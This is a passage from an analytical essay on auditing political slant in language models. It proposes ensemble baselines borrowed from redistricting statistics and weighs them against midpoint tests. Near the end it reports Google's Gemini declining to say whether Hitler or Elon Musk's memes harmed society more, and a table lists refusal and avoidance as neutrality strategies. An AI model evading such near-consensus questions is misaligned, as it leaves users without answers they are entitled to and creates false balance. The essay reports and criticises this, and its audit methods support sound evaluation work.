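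That calculation counts half of the answers that tie with the model's. With only six possible scores, many answers in the ensemble tie, and counting only the answers below the model's would make the rank too low. A perfectly neutral source would then average 0.36 with the 12–8 pool, instead of the 0.5 it averages when half of the ties are included.

The ensembles can be small. With 19 answers per question, the standard error rises only from 0.029 to 0.030. An audit of 100 questions would need 1,900 texts, so using human writers is more practical than it first appears.

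Independence between questions matters more than the size of the ensembles. If the 100 questions cover only 20 topics with five questions each, and ranks within a topic have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. An average rank of 0.60 is then only two standard errors from the centre.

An average can also hide slants in opposite directions. If a model leans far left on half the questions and far right on the rest, its average rank could be exactly 0.5. *Navigating the digital spectrum* notes the same problem with questionnaire averages. The auditor should therefore publish all the ranks as well as their average.

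### Low variety without slant

A model that always made three left-wing points and two right-wing ones from the 12–8 pool would rank at 0.49 on every question. A test for evenly spread ranks would reject the hypothesis that the model draws points at random, because its ranks would all be the same. Since they would all be near the centre, this would be evidence that the model repeats the same mix of points, not that it is slanted.

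Variety and balance can change separately. When Kim and colleagues asked models for diverse essays, the share that supported the proposition almost exactly matched the human share, but only 45% of GPT's main arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% for humans.

The distinction matters most when an auditor repeats a question. Suppose a model answers the question on capital punishment ten times and makes four points for abolition and one against every time. Random draws from the pool would produce this result in about one of every 850,000 sets of ten answers, so the model is not drawing at random. But a model with little variety will repeat some answer, and a four–one split is common in the ensemble. If the answers it repeats are to the left of the typical answer on some questions and to the right equally often on others, the model has no overall lean.

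The auditor should average the repeated answers to get one rank per question, and use the number of questions, not the number of answers, as the sample size. A thousand answers to one question can locate the model's position on that question very precisely, but they provide no evidence about its position on other questions.

### Errors by the scorer

Scorers should not know where an answer came from. In the study by Stray and colleagues, participants did not know which model had written an answer or what instructions it had followed. In an ensemble audit, scorers also should not know whether an answer came from the ensemble or from the model under test.

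If the same scorer rates the ensemble and the model's answer, a constant error doesn't change the answer's rank. A scorer that reads every text as slightly too left-wing, for example, shifts all the scores together. The location of the scale's centre therefore becomes less important. On the five-point scale in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the balanced score is 3, but if most neutral answers scored 2, the typical neutral score would be 2.

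The Grokipedia audit gives some support for relying on comparisons. The four models disagreed widely about how many articles were neutral, but each of them, including Grok, rated Grokipedia's articles further from neutral on average than Wikipedia's. The gap ranged from 0.04 points for Grok to 0.24 for Claude. Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human readers, so the four models could still share an error.

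Errors that affect only the model's answer are more dangerous. When the computer draws five points from a pool, the auditor knows exactly how many favour each side, but to score the model, someone has to find the points in its prose. Suppose the model is neutral, but the scorer mistakes a right-wing point for a left-wing one in 40% of its answers. With 12–8 pools, its average rank would be about 0.60, the same as for the slanted model above.

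To prevent this, the auditor can have the drawn points written up as ordinary answers and score them with the same scorer. Their style should match the model's as closely as possible. Kim and colleagues found that evaluators designed to reflect human preferences favoured essays by language models, so a scorer might also treat human and machine prose differently. Random scoring errors can instead hide a real slant, because they blur the difference between the model and the ensemble and pull the average rank toward 0.5.

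An auditor can measure these effects before testing any model by planting slanted answers, as Clark and colleagues did with biased maps. With 12–8 pools and a 5% false-alarm rate, an audit of 100 questions would have about a 95% chance of detecting a source that replaced one right-wing point with a left-wing one in 40% of its answers. If the source did this in only 20% of its answers, its average rank would be about 0.55, and the audit would miss it more often than not. A 95% chance of detecting that source would require about 400 questions.

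## The argument for replacing midpoints, premise by premise

An audit can include enough questions to detect a small slant and still compare the model with the wrong baseline. The case for replacing midpoints with ensembles rests on five premises:

1. A midpoint may be a result that neutral rules rarely produce.
2. People can specify acceptable answers without reference to which side gains.
3. A sampler can draw such answers from a stated target distribution.
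4. An answer in the far tail of that distribution is evidence of slant.
5. A result that is typical under the rules is acceptable.

An auditor who accepts all five has good reason to drop midpoints. A critic needs to defeat only one.

### Rare results and ideals

Neutral rules for drawing districts can make a midpoint impossible as well as rare. In Duchin's imaginary state of identical households, no map gives Democrats a single seat. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) argues that the opposite of gerrymandering is the absence of gerrymandering, rather than proportional representation or any other numerical standard.

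Defenders of partisan symmetry answer that a rare result can still be the right one. Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2021), in *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems*, use the example of the electoral college, the state-based system for choosing the US president. Democrats complain that they need more votes than Republicans to win. Suppose someone redrew the state borders thousands of times and found that most of the alternatives had an even larger bias. Democrats would still object, because their complaint is about how the real system treats the two parties. A person who keeps getting one-sided answers from a chatbot could likewise object to them even if most of the alternatives were more one-sided.

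Critics of symmetry mostly attack the way people measure it. In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) found that in each of Utah, Texas and North Carolina, at least one party could get its most extreme possible result from a map with good symmetry scores. In *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024) used a computer to search for maps that won one party as many districts as possible while keeping a score within a fixed limit, such as 8% for the efficiency gap. Each of the four scores they tried allowed extreme maps in at least some states, and one extreme map passed all four.

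Katz and colleagues reply that such problems come from judging symmetry only at the tied election and from ignoring uncertainty about future votes. This defends symmetry as an ideal but gives up the simple pass-or-fail test that makes midpoints attractive.

The ideal also doesn't require equal results. The simplest example in *Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies* (Katz, King and Rosenblatt, 2018) is a single district in which the candidate with more votes wins. The rule is fair because swapping the parties' labels would change only who wins. Similarly, a symmetrical language model would treat evidence the same way whichever side it favoured. An auditor could test this by giving a model two invented sets of studies that are identical except that the findings are reversed. If the model cited four studies for the side the evidence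 favoured and one for the other in both cases, it would be symmetrical, though neither answer would be balanced. The argument from symmetry therefore supports applying equal standards to both sides, but giving them equal space needs a separate justification.

### Rules that do not mention who gains

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, doubt that anyone can be neutral. They argue that moderate views are a political position like any other, that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger, and that the idea of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. They add that a model learns from data and ratings that carry the biases of the people who supplied them. Because its output is partly random, even a model that is neutral on average can give a slanted answer.

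They conclude that developers should aim for degrees of neutrality, and propose eight approximations. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the AI systems people use.

| Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users go without information they may need |
| Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | A fact such as current spending can sound like an endorsement |
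| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and both sides of politics alike | It cannot tailor answers to a user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's politics | It can reinforce the user's biases |
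| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's biases | Disclosure does not remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Users may meet contradictions and misinformation |

Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations some older models used. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, as they had hoped. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also presented several views in 68.8% of its answers about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer. So anyone who chooses an approximation must also decide which questions it suits.

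An ensemble would be another approximation. It does not need neutrality in the sense that Fisher and colleagues reject, because a rule can help one side without mentioning who gains, as compactness rules do for district maps. They acknowledge that a weaker neutrality may be possible, in which people justify a principle without claiming that one way of life is superior. The rule "Cite a source for every statistic" meets that standard. A null distribution measures how much random variation to expect.

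Such rules can be much more exact than an instruction to be fair. For *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers about the news, experts wrote named rules on neutrality with examples and reproducibility tests, and used about 300 labelled pairs of prompts and answers to calibrate an automated judge. But to decide which way a slanted answer leans, the judges consider signs such as accepted premises and unequal burdens of proof, which are harder to identify without political judgement. These signs may be useful for scoring answers, but an ensemble that excluded answers because of them would build the scorer's view of slant into the baseline. Rules about accuracy, relevance, sources and length are safer grounds for exclusion.

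### Weights for a space of texts

Sampling can work even when the number of possible answers is huge. *A Uniformly Random Solution to Algorithmic Redistricting* (2024) counts about 5.5 × 10^80 ways to divide a map of 421 nodes in two, and about 2.8 × 10^35 that meet limits on perimeter and population. A computer can check whether a map meets those limits, but no program can check whether an answer about abortion belongs to the set of acceptable answers, because people disagree about where that set ends.

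There is also no agreement on how to weight the texts. Suppose one argument has 1,000 acceptable phrasings and an opposing argument has 100. If every text is equally likely, the first argument will appear ten times as often, regardless of its merit. Researchers also disagree about how to weight redistricting maps, but they at least have laws that call for compact districts and several measures of compactness.

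Models used as the sampler may share the slant under test. Andrew Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans saw nearly all the major models as leaning the same way. Mixing models from different developers might not help. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three model families whose training data did not overlap, and ruled out shared datasets as the only cause of the slant.

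A pool of arguments that people have checked avoids both the problem of phrasing and the reliance on models, but the dispute is then over the choices made by whoever compiles the pool. An auditor can always state a distribution and sample from it but cannot prove that it is the right one, so any finding should take the form "unusual under these weights".

### Outliers without a culprit

People usually infer that someone drew an outlier map for partisan gain, and Ratliff and colleagues describe this as the standard reading. Intent matters because people and courts judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm. The White House (2025) also adopted an intent standard in its order on the AI that agencies buy.

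A model can lean politically without anyone intending it to. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* finds a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training documents and the stances of models on eight policy issues. This is good evidence that a lean can come from the data, although eight issues are few and a correlation cannot prove that the documents caused the models' views.

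This objection limits what an auditor may conclude about the developer, but the answer may still be slanted. A slanted answer affects its reader in the same way whether an engineer planned the slant or it came from internet text the model was trained on. The developer's responsibility can also change, because a company that learns of a slant and leaves it in place has made a choice, even if it did not create the slant on purpose.

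A more serious difficulty arises when a developer has aims that the criteria omit. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid graphic violence. When asked about capital punishment, the model leaves out the details of murders that supporters of execution often mention, so its answers fall in the tail of the ensemble's distribution. The auditor can add the same rule to the ensemble. If the model's answers are no longer in the tail, the rule explains the lean, although supporters of execution could reasonably object to the rule's effect.

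### Typical and fair

The idea that a typical result is acceptable has a history in voting law. *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights* traces one version to a 2008 case in which Judge Easterbrook proposed measuring the dilution of minority votes against the result of a race-neutral process that draws compact districts. The obvious objection is that any disadvantage geography already creates would then count as acceptable. Likewise, if an ensemble of answers is the baseline, any lean in the body of sources would count as acceptable.

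Some people who build ensembles agree with the objection. Duchin and Schoenbach (2022), in *Redistricting for Proportionality*, give the example of sharing a limited amount of food between a small child and a large adult. Equal or random portions would be neutral, but it would be better to make sure neither goes hungry.

They also compared several congressional maps of North Carolina. A bipartisan panel of retired judges drew one without partisan data, and it resembled the typical map in an ensemble of 100,000. But it missed the proportional result by more than one seat in each of the four presidential and Senate elections they would use for a legal test. A journalist's hand-drawn map, designed to be proportional, came much closer. The typical result was therefore avoidable, and unfair by the standard of proportionality.

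Katz and colleagues similarly argue that mapmakers who do not know where each party's voters live cannot intend to harm either party, but can still do so. Such mapmakers could even happen to draw the same map that a partisan would have drawn.

The best reply is that people who accept rules for good reasons should also accept the rules' ordinary consequences. This is persuasive when the reasons for the rules also support the result. For example, if an answer must be accurate and accuracy makes it one-sided, the lean is not objectionable. But nobody chose the body of political writing as a whole. It partly reflects who had the time and money to write, so an argument's frequency in it is a poor reason to repeat the argument often.

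A narrower version of the premise holds. If a model's answers are typical of an ensemble built from its sources, the model has probably not added a lean of its own, though the sources may still have one.

### A question where the evidence favours one side

Suppose someone asks whether rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. For illustration, imagine that 100 studies meet the criteria, 95 of them find a reduction, and an answer has room to cite four. If every set of four is equally likely, 81% of answers cite only studies that find a reduction, while 1.1% cite two studies on each side. An auditor who used equal space as the midpoint would approve of the even split and penalise the much more common answers that cite only studies finding a reduction.

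The argument for ensembles works well here because researchers can judge a study's data and methods without looking at its conclusion, and an auditor can give better studies more weight. An answer that cites two studies on each side is rightly an outlier because it misrepresents the research. The typical answer is acceptable because good evidence supports it.

The argument is most vulnerable if the published studies are a biased selection. Suppose journals had rejected many sound studies that found no reduction, and that with those included, the full set would have split 80–20. An even split would then appear in 15% of answers instead of 1.1%. Sampling from the published studies could not reveal this bias, so the auditor would need outside evidence, such as a register of studies that researchers began but never published.

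Someone also has to decide whether a question is a matter of evidence. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing how a model should answer, but admit that it doesn't work well for questions such as whether human activity causes climate change. Hall wants models to say so when the evidence is overwhelming, but calls it "enormously difficult" to decide where the evidence is settled. He suggests that developers document when a model defaults to neutrality and when it asserts a conclusion.

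### A question of pure value

Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong for the state to execute a murderer, assuming that courts never make mistakes and that executions neither deter crime nor save money. The answer depends on views about justice, mercy and the proper power of the state. An auditor can still require answers to be relevant and clearly written, but can reject very few of them as inaccurate.

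The weights are now arbitrary, because no study can show that an argument from mercy should appear twice as often as one from just deserts. Counting arguments in books or surveys would measure their popularity, and Stray and colleagues point out that researchers who compare models with public opinion do not argue that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. An outlier might therefore show only that the model and the auditor weight the arguments differently, and an answer is not fair just because it is typical.

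A midpoint has a better justification here. Stray and colleagues say the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. Equal approval follows from that purpose without any claim about what a neutral process would produce. Equal approval was also achievable in their experiment, where each of the 20 issues had an answer with an approval score above 0.60 on both sides.

But the auditor has to identify the sides correctly. Participants' views on the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide, so equal approval from liberals and conservatives would be a poor substitute for equal approval from the death penalty's supporters and opponents.

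Midpoints also fail on questions of value that almost everyone answers the same way. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Hall reports that Gemini left it to each individual to decide. An ensemble would have shown this answer to be an outlier under almost any sensible weights.

| Premise | Evidence favours one side | Pure value |
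|---|---|---|
| Neutral rules may rarely produce the midpoint | Holds | Depends on arbitrary weights |
| Criteria need not mention who gains | Holds if people accept the tests of quality | Holds, but the criteria exclude little |
| A sampler can draw from a stated distribution | Holds, with weights based on quality | Holds, but no distribution is clearly right |
| An outlier is evidence of slant | Holds unless an omitted aim explains it | Weak unless nearly all sensible weights agree |
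| A typical result is acceptable | Holds if the body of evidence is sound | Fails |

Most political questions involve both facts and values. An auditor could split an answer on capital punishment into its claims about deterrence and its arguments about justice, then compare the claims with an ensemble and the arguments with a midpoint.

### An auditor who picks the ensemble

An analyst who wants a particular verdict can look for an ensemble that produces it. *Models, Race, and the Law* (Duchin and Spencer, 2021) tested the method that *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights* uses to count opportunity districts, where minority voters have a realistic chance of electing their preferred candidate. For a single map of the Texas state House, the method could count any number of these districts from 34 to 51, depending on the analyst's choices.

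An auditor can also manipulate the spread of an ensemble's slant scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 2.5 is further left than 99.4% of the ensemble. If the auditor loosens the criteria to admit partisan essays from both sides, the standard deviation might double while the average stays at 0. The same answer would then be further left than only 89% of the ensemble, and the model would pass.

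The simplest safeguard is to publish the criteria, weights, scoring method and cut-off before collecting any of the model's answers. This prevents an auditor from adjusting the baseline after seeing the result, but not from choosing a biased one at the start. The questions can stay secret until the audit, so that developers cannot train a model to pass.

Sensitivity checks help with that. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that Pennsylvania's constitution forbids mapmakers to divide counties "unless absolutely necessary", which researchers must somehow turn into numbers. One of their suggested checks resembles a method from Bayesian statistics that uses covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If the ensemble's weights are proportional to e^(−λJ), where J is a penalty and λ its strength, then the average slant score s changes with λ at the rate

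−Cov(J, s)

Suppose J counts the uncited claims in an answer, higher scores are further left, and the covariance is 0.3. Raising λ by 0.1 would move the average score to the right by about 0.03. An auditor can calculate this shift from the existing ensemble and publish it for every disputed setting. The formula is reliable only for small changes, so a large change still requires a new sample.

For a stronger check, each party could nominate a team to build its own ensemble from the same published criteria, and the auditor would report the model's rank in every ensemble. *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses* (2022) did something similar after a dispute over Pennsylvania's maps, building ensembles with several public programs and comparing the results with the experts' testimony. If the teams disagree about a model, they can swap settings one at a time until they find the one that caused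 the difference. Neither team should work for the model's developer, for the same reason that Hall objects to companies grading their own models.

### Reporting a midpoint and an ensemble together

An auditor can use both a midpoint and a sampled baseline. Duchin notes that researchers can calculate a midpoint score, such as the efficiency gap, for every map in an ensemble. McWhorter and DeFord did this for New Hampshire's State Senate and found that the real map fell in the Republican tail of the ensemble on measures of partisan symmetry. A score's distance from zero shows how far the map is from symmetry, and the map's rank in the ensemble shows how much of that distance is normal for the state.

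The two results are most useful when they disagree. If a model's answers are far from the midpoint but typical of the ensemble, the lean probably comes from the sources or the criteria, which people can debate. If an answer is at the midpoint but an outlier in the ensemble, the model may be creating false balance, as in the answer that cites two studies on each side of the rent control question.

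A sampled baseline cannot fix a poor score, though. Ratliff and colleagues found that a map can have an extreme mean–median difference without giving either party an unusual number of seats, so they advise against using this score even with an ensemble. A slant score that measures political text inaccurately would be just as unhelpful.

A bill that Democrats in Congress proposed in 2021 suggests how to use a midpoint and a sampled baseline together. As Duchin and Schoenbach explain, it would have set a target share of seats for each party and tested congressional maps against four recent elections. Courts would presume that a map was a gerrymander if, in at least two of those elections, it missed the target by more than one seat or 7% of seats, whichever was greater. The state could then rebut the presumption. If the target were proportionality, Massachusetts could do so by showing that no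 map would come close enough.

An auditor of a language model could follow the same order, starting with a quick test of equal treatment. If the model failed, the developer could defend it by building an ensemble under criteria fixed in advance and showing how rarely acceptable answers come closer to the midpoint than the model's do. The auditor would commission a rival ensemble to check the defence. This would limit the laborious work of building ensembles to disputed cases, but it would miss models that pass the first test by giving false balance. To catch those, the auditor would also need ensembles for some questions on which the evidence is lopsided.
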